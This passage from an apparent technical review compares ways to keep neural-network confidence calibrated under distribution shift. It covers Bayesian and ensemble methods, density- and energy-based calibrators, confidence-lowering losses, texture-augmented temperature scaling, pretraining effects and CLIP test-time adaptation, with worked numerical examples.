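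Ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks from ordinary training, in which the unused weights are close to zero. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. In some respects, these methods work under shift because they only roughly approximate Bayesian averaging, so their success is poor evidence that Bayesian averaging itself protects a classifier.

Calibration suffered less than accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average had a lower ECE than a single network on average, but a higher one on some corruptions, such as strong pixelation. When the corruption was strong, its ECE was much worse than an ensemble's. Seligmann and colleagues also evaluated HMC samples from earlier work. At the highest corruption strength, these samples were less overconfident than the study's single network (by 5.4 percentage points against 21.7) but also less accurate (59%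 against 69%).

Methods that came closer to HMC did not always have better calibrated predictions. The ensemble of SWAG networks matched the HMC predictions much better than the ordinary ensemble did, but it was underconfident by 8 to 12 points. Seligmann and colleagues mention the criticism that separate HMC runs disagree, so their samples may not represent the true posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem by using a prior that lets the first-layer weights vary little in directions in which the training images don't vary. On CIFAR-10, this brought the ECE of the Bayesian average to about that of an ensemble. It didn't restore accuracy on every corruption, and the compute HMC requires limited the tests to small networks.

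### Randomising part of a large model

Training ten copies of a large model is rarely practical, so recent methods keep the pretrained model fixed and add uncertainty to a small part of it. *Beyond Accuracy* tested small classifiers on top of models pretrained on satellite images. Averaging several of these classifiers only partly reduced overconfidence under heavy cloud. A Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to training examples, reduced it more, roughly halving the signed ECE at similar accuracy.

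That result may not carry over to other data. Ovadia and colleagues found that a last-layer Gaussian process did no better than the other last-layer methods on CIFAR-10. Seligmann and colleagues tested a related method that cut ECE on FMoW from 35.3% to 17.9% but lowered accuracy from 52% to 41%. On iWildCam, its ECE was slightly higher than that of a single network.

For language models, much of this work builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*:

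$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the number of columns of *B* and rows of *A*, and *α* is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes *B* and *A* random by learning a distribution over even smaller matrices that generate them. Each draw gives a slightly different fine-tuned model, and the spread of the draws reflects uncertainty. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA.

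Lin and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and report reductions in ECE of up to 84% and strong calibration under shift. The 84% is the best case, so it doesn't indicate how much a typical user would gain. The method is also limited because all draws share the same pretrained weights and can differ only through the small update. If the pretrained model represents two different kinds of input in the same way, the draws may all make the same mistake, as the DistilBERT ensembles may have done.

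Another approach applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each word or word fragment to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) treats the router's scores as uncertain. One version draws several sets of scores for each input, averages the resulting probabilities over experts and then chooses the experts. This adds less than 1% to the computation. It lowered ECE by up to 94%, but that figure comes from data similar to those used for fine-tuning.

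Li and Wicker emphasise that the router's uncertainty made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, improving the usual detection score by 12%. Detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. A model that is 98% confident on every familiar question and 90% confident on every unfamiliar one separates them perfectly, but if it answers only half of the unfamiliar questions correctly, it is overconfident on them by 40 percentage points.

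*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) shows that a model's uncertainty signal can improve without improving its calibration. Its method consults more experts when the router is uncertain and fewer when it isn't. With the same average computation as a model that always uses four experts, it raised accuracy on harder and more ambiguous inputs from 50.3% to 53.1% and improved the detection score from 0.640 to 0.668. But its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.186 compared with 0.175 for the fixed number of experts.

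## Experiments with methods that see only source data

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a classifier. Several methods that need less compute are meant to prepare a single network for unseen shifts, using labelled data from one source and sometimes a few distorted or unrelated images. Tests of these methods have mostly used ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which add the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR images.

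### Fitting the calibrator to noisy images

A temperature fitted on clean source images is usually too low for degraded ones. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, therefore fit the calibrator to images they have degraded themselves:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on held-out source images.
2. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels, from that value down to random guessing.
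3. For each level, search for the amount of random pixel noise that lowers accuracy to it.
4. Pool the ten noisy copies of the images, keep their original labels, and fit an ordinary calibrator to them.

In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) expose a trained network to corrupted images before calibrating its outputs.

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images that they rotated, sheared, moved or zoomed, and on ImageNet photographs with the standard corruptions, which include several kinds of noise. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over the networks they tested.

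| Calibration | CIFAR-10, four networks | ImageNet, seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 11.3 |
| Temperature fitted on clean images | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Temperature fitted on noisy images | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Isotonic regression on clean images | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| Isotonic regression on noisy images | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The CIFAR-10 result is more impressive because rotating an image has little in common with adding noise to its pixels. On ImageNet, fitting on noisy images helped isotonic regression far more than temperature scaling. For the VGG19 network, it raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 4.5% to 9.3%, compared with 5.7% for no calibration. With every calibrator tested, fitting on noisy images also improved the calibration of a ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds.

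However, the test images, like the noisy ones, range from unaltered to so distorted that the network does little better than guess, at least for many of the distortions. Tomani and colleagues also compute a single ECE over all ten strengths of a distortion, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a network's accuracy falls evenly from 95% to 10% over the ten levels while its confidence stays the same at every level. Fitting a temperature to the pooled images sets confidence to the average accuracy, 52.5%. The pooled ECE is then zero, although confidence is 42.5 percentage points too low on clean images, 42.5 points too high on the most distorted ones, and off by 24 points on average.

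The Brier score doesn't allow such cancelling, and it improved less. For temperature scaling on ImageNet, it fell from 0.651 when fitted on clean images to 0.649 when fitted on noisy ones. On clean and slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling fitted on noisy images did about as badly as no calibration. Isotonic regression stayed well calibrated on clean images, presumably because it can correct high and low confidence by different amounts. It also changed some predicted classes, but this hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet.

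### Raising the temperature far from the training data

Adding noise to the calibration images involves a guess about the shift. Density-aware calibration (DAC), which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, proposed partly for this reason, needs only ordinary held-out source images. It gives each input its own temperature, which rises with the input's distance from the training data:

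$$T(x)=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\ge 0\ \text{ for } l\ge 1$$

Here *s<sub>l</sub>(x)* is the distance from the input to its *k*-th nearest training example, measured with the features in layer *l*. For CIFAR-10, *k* is 50. The weights *w<sub>l</sub>* minimise the squared error of the probabilities on held-out source images. They can't be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on unusual inputs. Another post-hoc method, such as temperature scaling, then adjusts the result.

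Suppose the method uses one layer, with *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 and *w*<sub>1</sub> = 5, and two images each have a score difference of 3 between two classes. An image at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.88. An image at distance 0.5 gets a temperature of 3 and a confidence of 0.73. A single temperature would give both images the same confidence.

Tomani and colleagues tested 12 networks on 18 kinds of corruption. They computed ECE separately for each kind and strength, counting clean images as strength zero, and then averaged the results. The average was 18.1% without calibration, 7.3% with a temperature fitted on source data, and 6.1% with DAC added, so most of the improvement came from the temperature. Adding DAC to five post-hoc methods on each network still lowered average ECE in 59 of 60 cases, and it hardly changed calibration on clean images.

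The benefit of DAC varied between networks. With temperature scaling, DAC lowered ECE from 11.5% to 6.5% for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, but left it at 8.8% for a DenseNet. A vision transformer that was already well calibrated had an ECE of 3.8% both without any calibration and with DAC plus temperature scaling. DAC gave the most weight to a few hidden layers and none to the final scores, which are all that most post-hoc methods use. Which layers matter depends on the network and the data, and using every layer didn't necessarily improve calibration, perhaps because the weights then overfit.

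DAC uses source images to learn how error relates to distance from the training data. Most of these images lie close to that data, so DAC has to extrapolate the relation to images much farther away. The relation can also be wrong. In the scanner example, a hospital might buy a third type of scanner whose sharper images are far from the training data but easier to classify, and DAC would lower confidence on them. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) also objects that DAC ignores the labels of the neighbours. At equal distances, an input whose neighbours belong to several classes is harder to classify than one whose neighbours share one class.

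### Energy-based calibration

Converting scores to probabilities discards their overall level. For example, the scores (6, 4) and (3, 1) both give the first class a probability of 0.88. Energy-based calibration (EBS), from Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, uses this level as a sign of whether a prediction is right. It computes the energy of an input from the scores *z<sub>k</sub>*:

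$$F(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −6.13 for the first pair and −3.13 for the second. Inputs that a network recognises tend to have large scores and therefore low energy. The method works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature *T*<sub>0</sub> to held-out source images.
2. Add some images unrelated to the task, such as house numbers or textures, and count every prediction on them as wrong.
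3. Fit one bell curve, *P*<sub>right</sub>, to the energies of correct predictions and another, *P*<sub>wrong</sub>, to those of wrong predictions.
4. Give each input the temperature

$$T(x)=T_0-\theta_1P_{\text{right}}(F(x))+\theta_2P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x))$$

and choose *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> to minimise the squared error of the probabilities.

If *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are positive, an energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature and one typical of wrong predictions raises it. If the energy is far from the centre of both curves, both terms are close to zero, so the input gets the ordinary temperature *T*<sub>0</sub> even though it may be the most unusual input.

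A small number of unrelated images is enough. Kim and Kwon used 100 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100, alongside 5,000 held-out source images. For ImageNet, they used 3,500 unrelated images and 12,500 held-out source images. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the networks for each dataset and over clean images and five strengths of corruption. The version of isotonic regression used here doesn't change the predicted class.

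| Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 9.7 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Isotonic regression on source | 6.7 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| EBS | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

EBS had a lower ECE than any of the six standard calibrators for all ten networks, but its advantage over temperature scaling on ImageNet was small. Roschewitz and colleagues also point out that the comparison favours EBS because the other calibrators had no access to the unrelated images. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from using energy and how much came from using those images.

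Some of the improvement may come from lower confidence overall. If the separate temperatures singled out unfamiliar images, confidence should distinguish those images from ordinary ones better than it does under temperature scaling. But for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUC for telling CIFAR-100 test images from textures was nearly the same with EBS (0.750) as with temperature scaling (0.748), where 0.5 is chance.

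Combining EBS with DAC did not reliably help either. On corrupted images, adding DAC lowered the ECE of EBS from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 6.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0% to 5.7% on ImageNet. DAC improved the two other calibrators in this comparison on all three datasets. It may help EBS less because EBS already captures much of the same information.

### Training losses that lower confidence

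A developer can also discourage overconfidence during training. Log loss rewards a network for becoming ever more confident on examples it already classifies correctly, and three common changes to the loss weaken this incentive.

Label smoothing changes the label. With *C* classes, it replaces the usual target *y*, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, with

$$\tilde y=(1-\lambda)\,y+\frac{\lambda}{C}$$

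With *λ* = 0.1 and ten classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is lowest when the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.91, and rises above that.

Entropy regularisation leaves the label alone and rewards uncertainty. It subtracts a multiple of the entropy *H(p)*, the quantity that Tent minimises during adaptation:

$$L=-\sum_k y_k\ln p_k-\alpha H(p)$$

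A common value of *α* is 0.1. As the predicted probability approaches 1, raising it further reduces the log loss only slightly, and the drop in entropy begins to outweigh that reduction.

Focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident:

$$L=-\sum_k y_k\,(1-p_k)^{\gamma}\ln p_k$$

With *γ* = 3, an example whose labelled class has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1³ = 0.001. The slope of the loss at that point is about 1/260 of the slope of log loss, so training does little to raise the probability further. A popular version uses *γ* = 5 when the probability of the labelled class is below 0.2 and *γ* = 3 otherwise.

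These losses lower confidence even when it was already calibrated, because they aren't proper scoring rules. The table shows the probability that minimizes expected loss in a two-class problem.

| True probability | Log loss | Label smoothing, *λ* = 0.05 | Entropy regularisation, *α* = 0.1 | Focal loss, *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

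All three methods, focal loss most of all, would make a network underconfident if it would otherwise have learned the true probabilities. These methods improve calibration in practice because large networks trained on log loss tend to be overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel. Their formulas don't account for the shift, so the correction would be the right size on a new distribution only by luck.

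### Filtering out fine detail

Frequency-aware gradient rectification is meant to change what the network relies on as well as how confident it is. In *Gradient Rectification for Robust Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe that networks often use fine textures as shortcuts. A network may, for instance, recognise birds by the leaves around them. Blur, noise or a different camera easily changes such detail, while overall shapes survive. A later version appeared at ICML 2026 as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*.

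In each pass through the training data, the method filters about 5% of the images. It splits them into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern so that most of the fine ones disappear. The network then trains on filtered and unfiltered images together, using a variant of focal loss.

Filtering can make the network underconfident on ordinary images. To prevent this, the method computes two gradients at every step. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The main gradient *g* comes from the classification loss on the mixed images, and a second gradient *c* comes from a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered images. If the two conflict, which means that *g* · *c* is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

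$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

Otherwise it uses *g* unchanged. Suppose the network has two weights, with *g* = (3, −1) and *c* = (0, 1). Following *g* would increase the second weight, which would increase the calibration loss. The correction gives *g′* = (3, 0), so training changes only the first weight.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small corrected step doesn't increase the calibration loss, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The guarantee applies to training images, which a large network can classify almost perfectly, so it doesn't ensure calibration on new images, even those from the source.

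The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50, in percent, averaged over 15 types of image corruption at five strengths. The columns marked *T* show results after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on clean held-out images. MaxEnt is a loss that keeps predictions close to statistics of the training data.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, *T* | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C, *T* |
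|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 22.6 | 15.2 | 38.3 | 14.1 |
| Label smoothing | 13.7 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Focal loss | 14.7 | 13.9 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| MaxEnt | 11.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Gradient rectification | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 10.5 |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced ECE by almost nine percentage points compared with log loss, but the two networks had the same ECE once a temperature fitted on source data had corrected their confidence on clean images. The advantage of label smoothing there therefore came from lower confidence on all images. Gradient rectification kept its advantage on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 label smoothing with a temperature did about as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing without a temperature had a lower ECE on corrupted images than gradient rectification (14.0% against 16.5%).

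The CIFAR-10 result may also be less stable than it looks. These figures come from retraining only the last layer of an existing network, which took 0.29 hours on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch gave a similar ECE of 6.8% on CIFAR-10-C. But in a separate test of batch sizes, the ECE was 12.2% at the same batch size of 128, which is worse than MaxEnt. It ranged from 7.8% with batches of 32 to 14.8% with batches of 512.

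The corruptions also suit the method because its filter follows the steps of JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 test corruptions. Several others, such as blur, also remove fine detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were smaller on Office-Home, where the target images differ in style. On FMoW satellite images, their method lowered ECE from 41.9% to 25.1%, while a temperature fitted to the network trained on log loss lowered it to 5.7%.

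### What corrupted images can show

Nearly all corruptions make images harder to classify, and networks usually stay too confident on them. Lowering confidence everywhere will therefore often look like an improvement. Suppose all predictions at a given strength of corruption share one confidence, with the following values in percent:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
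| Accuracy | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | |
| Confidence | 95 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 86 | 82 | |
| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 9.8 |
| Gap after subtracting 8 from confidence | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6.2 |

Subtracting eight percentage points from every confidence cuts the average calibration error by more than a third, even though this adjustment uses no information about the images and ruins calibration on the clean ones. The average over all six conditions doesn't reveal this harm because five of the six are corrupted. DAC and EBS were tested using similar averages.

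Results on clean data can show whether a method simply lowers confidence on every input. In the satellite image tests in *Beyond Accuracy*, the Gaussian process that roughly halved signed ECE under heavy cloud also tripled ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Gradient rectification passes this check on CIFAR-10. On clean images, accuracy was 95.1% and ECE 0.6%, so average confidence was at least 94.5%. On corrupted images, accuracy was 75.5% and ECE 7.1%, so average confidence was at most 82.6%. Confidence therefore fell by at least 11.9 points as accuracy fell by about 20, and a uniform reduction could not produce that drop.

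Passing the check doesn't show that confidence would respond correctly to other shifts. A new domain can be easier than the source, as the PACS photographs were for the network that consistency-guided temperature scaling made underconfident. Corruptions also leave the class proportions unchanged, so these tests can't show what happens when a disease becomes more common. The right correction can be hard to guess even when only the subject of the images is new. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on unseen subtypes of familiar classes. A temperature fitted on the known subtypes lowered ECE on the new ones by 18% to 57%, but on one dataset the ECE for new subtypes was still 17.8%, compared with 1.4% for known subtypes.

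According to Roschewitz and colleagues, most studies of calibration under shift have used only artificial corruptions. In their tests on natural shifts, methods designed for shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler calibrators.

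## Comparisons of calibrators, training losses and pretraining on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested many of these methods on shifts that arise in ordinary use, and had no method of their own to promote. Their eight tasks are all image classification:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, Entity30 | 17 or 30 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
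| CameLyon | Tumour or not | Tissue from three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |
| CXR | Disease or no finding | Chest X-rays from one collection | X-rays from another collection |
| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic retinopathy | One collection of eye images | Two collections from other countries |
| EMBED | Four grades of breast density | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners and another image type |
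| iWildCam | 182 classes of wildlife photograph | Some camera locations | New locations |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |

On each task they trained six types of network from scratch and fine-tuned four or five pretrained ones, using five losses: log loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They trained each combination of task, network and loss once, which produced 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. They then calibrated the networks with temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and the energy-based method EBS.

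No method had access to target images, so the study doesn't cover label-shift correction, although class frequencies changed in four of the tasks.

### Calibrating with unrelated images

To make the comparison with EBS fair, Roschewitz and colleagues gave its unrelated images to the other calibrators too. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

1. Take the labelled source images held out for calibration.
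2. Add photographs of textures, about one for every ten source images.
3. Label each texture with equal probabilities for all *C* classes, 1/*C* each.
4. Fit one temperature to the combined set by log loss.

Log loss on a texture is lowest when the network gives every class equal probability, so textures that receive high confidence raise the temperature. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on every image and is right on 95% of source images. With 1,000 source images and 100 textures, the single confidence that minimizes log loss is (950 + 50)/1,100, or 0.91, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.28. If the network is right on 85% of target images, its overconfidence on them falls from 10 percentage points to 6.

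In the experiments on networks trained from scratch, calibrators that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight datasets, by both ECE and Brier score. Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent of these and at least as good as EBS. Once all calibrators had the textures, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of EBS's advantage in earlier tests may therefore have come from the extra texture images rather than the energy formula.

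The textures helped on the medical datasets too, even though they look more like the photographs in Living17 than like X-rays or tissue samples. Because they didn't need to resemble the task's images, one small collection of unlabeled pictures serves every task, so the method takes little work to apply.

The evidence is good but has some weaknesses. The significance test counts each pairing of a network type with a dataset as a separate observation, but the six networks tested on the same dataset face the same shift, so there are really only eight tasks. The choice of one texture for every ten source images also rests partly on results from the shifted test sets, which a developer wouldn't have. The best proportion varied between datasets, though 10% gave a good balance between source and target on most.

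The reported errors are also averages over several networks, but a hospital normally runs only one, and its error can differ widely from the average. For example, two networks with ECEs of 2% and 12% average 7%.

Adding density-aware calibration (DAC) helped substantially on the mammograms but made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. On the tissue images, it made EBS and one form of isotonic regression worse under shift. The almost uniform improvements in the original DAC paper were on artificial corruptions.

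### Why gains under shift cost calibration on the source

In the two-class example, the textures left the network underconfident by 4 points on source images. No single temperature can calibrate both source and target images, because the network gives both the same confidence but is right on 95% of source images and 85% of target images. Any confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 leaves errors on the two that add up to 10 points. Too many textures make calibration worse on both. With as many textures as source images, confidence would fall to 0.725, which is 22.5 points too low on the source and 12.5 points too low on the target.

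Real networks usually give somewhat lower confidence to shifted images, which makes the conflict milder. To remove it, a calibrator would have to identify the inputs the network classifies less reliably and lower confidence only on those.

Roschewitz and colleagues saw the trade-off on five of the eight datasets: Living17, Entity30, CameLyon, CXR and RETINA. It was clearest for the calibrators that used textures. Some of these calibrators had a much higher ECE on the source than ordinary calibrators.

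Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what share of the classifier's cases will be shifted. In the example, the textures reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy only if more than half of all cases come from the target. They reduce the average squared gap, which gives large errors more weight, once that share exceeds about 20%. A developer who expects mostly familiar cases may therefore do better with ordinary temperature scaling, even though it ranks lower in tests on shifted data.

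### What the training loss contributes

Without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best. Among networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of log loss. Neither method was as consistent alone. The choice of loss had little effect on accuracy.

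The formulas suggest a simple reason. Suppose a network fits a two-class training set perfectly. The confidence at which each loss stops rewarding further increases, at the strengths used in the study, is as follows:

| Loss | Confidence with the lowest training loss |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 100% |
| Entropy regularisation, *α* = 0.1 | 99.995% |
| Label smoothing, *λ* = 0.05 | 97.5% |
| Both | 96.4% |

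Entropy regularisation alone hardly restrains such a network, because the log loss of a wrong label grows without limit while the reward for uncertainty is small. Adding label smoothing moves the optimum away from certainty, which gives the entropy term more influence.

But the combination is also the strongest of these three penalties. Label smoothing alone with *λ* = 0.073, a value within the usual range, would also stop at 96.4%. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the strengths fixed, arguing that nobody could tune them for an unseen shift, so their results don't show whether the combination is better than somewhat stronger label smoothing.

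The advantage disappeared after post-hoc calibration. No loss then consistently beat log loss, and for nearly all calibrators the remaining differences between losses weren't significant. One would expect this if the losses mainly change the overall level of confidence, because a temperature fitted on source data resets that level.

Without post-hoc calibration, the combined loss also didn't differ significantly under shift from any calibrator that used textures. Both approaches lower confidence in advance, and both can hurt calibration on the source. The combined loss is therefore mainly useful when post-hoc calibration, such as fitting a temperature, isn't possible.

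### Calibrating an ensemble before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random sets of three trained networks. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration strategy they used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble. On the source data of five datasets, fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble worked better.

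Rahaman and Thiery's formula explains both results. Averaging lowers confidence, so members that are calibrated on the source form an ensemble that is underconfident there. Under shift, the members are overconfident and usually disagree more, so lowering confidence improves calibration. Fitting a temperature after averaging restores the ensemble's confidence on the source, which undoes the reduction that would have helped under shift.

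Suppose an ensemble is right on 96% of source images and 87% of target images. If averaging lowers confidence by 3 points on the source and 7 on the target, and each member starts at 95%, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Calibration | Confidence on source | Confidence on target |
|---|---|---|
| Members first | 92% (4 points too low) | 88% (1 too high) |
| Ensemble afterwards | 96% (correct) | 93% (6 too high) |
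| Members first, with textures | 87% (9 too low) | 83% (4 too low) |

The last row shows how textures can harm an ensemble. Textures and averaging both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too much. In the experiments, textures often made ensembles worse under shift, particularly on the eye images, mammograms and tissue images, and did even more damage on the source data. The advice is therefore to use textures for a single network, but only ordinary temperature scaling for the members of an ensemble.

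The study tested significance only for single networks trained from scratch, so its ensemble results rest on how consistent the pattern was across datasets. Those results also cover only images. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of a small language model brought almost no improvement on text.

### What pretraining changes

Ensembles of fine-tuned networks had the best calibration in the study. Fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator. The difference was largest in the Brier score, which also reflects the fine-tuned networks' higher accuracy, but it appeared in ECE too.

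Size doesn't explain why pretrained networks were better calibrated. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, and a vision transformer that started from the pretrained weights of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. The other findings for single networks also held after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling with textures had the best average calibration over source and target on six of the eight datasets.

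Researchers have disagreed about how much pretraining matters for calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, which contradicted the earlier view that more accurate networks are more overconfident. It also found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues studied a different question by comparing a pretrained network with one that had no pretraining.

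The content of the pretraining images may also matter. *Beyond Accuracy* compared eight encoders (networks that turn an image into features) pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. On clean satellite images, the two groups had nearly the same ECE, 0.034 and 0.038. Under artificial cloud, noise and motion blur, the satellite encoders had the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and strength. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, moderately heavy cloud raised ECE to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others.

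One possible reason is that the satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were corrupted. The similarity between features of clean and corrupted images was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. A classifier that receives nearly unchanged features tends to stay about as confident, even if the features have lost the information needed to classify the image. This is only a correlation, and the two groups also differ in architecture and training. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had equally stable features but was the least overconfident encoder.

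### When correcting an underconfident network backfires

Newer pretrained networks can be underconfident on source data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, when it compared them with three older ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision transformer.

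As Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images more strongly, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the recent ones. The same pattern appeared on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, where ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs for the recent networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. The recent networks also lost accuracy, but they had been underconfident on the original images, so the loss brought their accuracy closer to their confidence.

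Post-hoc calibration can then do harm. On images with the two highest strengths of corruption, temperature scaling left EVA with an ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no calibration at all, and the other three calibrators also made it worse. The following two-class example shows how this happens. The network is underconfident by 9 points on the source, and the temperature that corrects this is 0.67:

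| | Source | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence without calibration | 77% (9 points too low) | 73% (7 too low) | 62% (2 too high) |
| Confidence after calibration | 86% (correct) | 82% (2 too high) | 68% (8 too high) |

A temperature below 1 raises confidence on every input, including those where the network was no longer underconfident. The initial underconfidence had offset the overconfidence caused by the shift, and calibrating on source data removed that offset. This is the same trade-off as with textures. A developer without target labels also can't tell where a mild shift ends and a severe one begins.

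The degree of shift at which calibration began to do harm differed between networks. Calibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2 but harmed it on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. It harmed EVA even on ImageNetV2, while an older vision transformer and a ResNet improved on both datasets. Even after a harmful correction, the recent networks remained better calibrated than the older ones, so these results are not a reason to return to an older network. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, but their results support the scaling only when the expected shift is mild.

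Adding textures to the calibration set might reduce the harm, since they would keep the temperature from falling as far, but Hekler and colleagues didn't test this. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift with texture-based calibration than with no calibration, so post-hoc correction doesn't always harm the calibration of a pretrained network.

The unusual robustness of the recent networks also didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar images, not from the architecture. If so, it would be weakest for specialised images that look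 unlike anything in the pretraining data. For ordinary photographs, the pretraining data may already include images like the shifted ones, even when the shift is new to the developer.

The study can't separate the effects of pretraining, image augmentation and regularisation, any of which could cause the initial underconfidence. It also tested only six networks on ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because an earlier ResNet-50 got them wrong, which puts the ResNet-50 in this comparison at a disadvantage.

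### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, CLIP had an average ECE of 5.0% on four variants of ImageNet: newer photographs, difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renderings. Five methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled test images raised its accuracy but made its calibration much worse. The table shows averages over the four variants, in percent.

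| Adaptation method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with source-fitted temperature | ECE with restored uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| TPT | 59.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TDA | 58.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | 63.9 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
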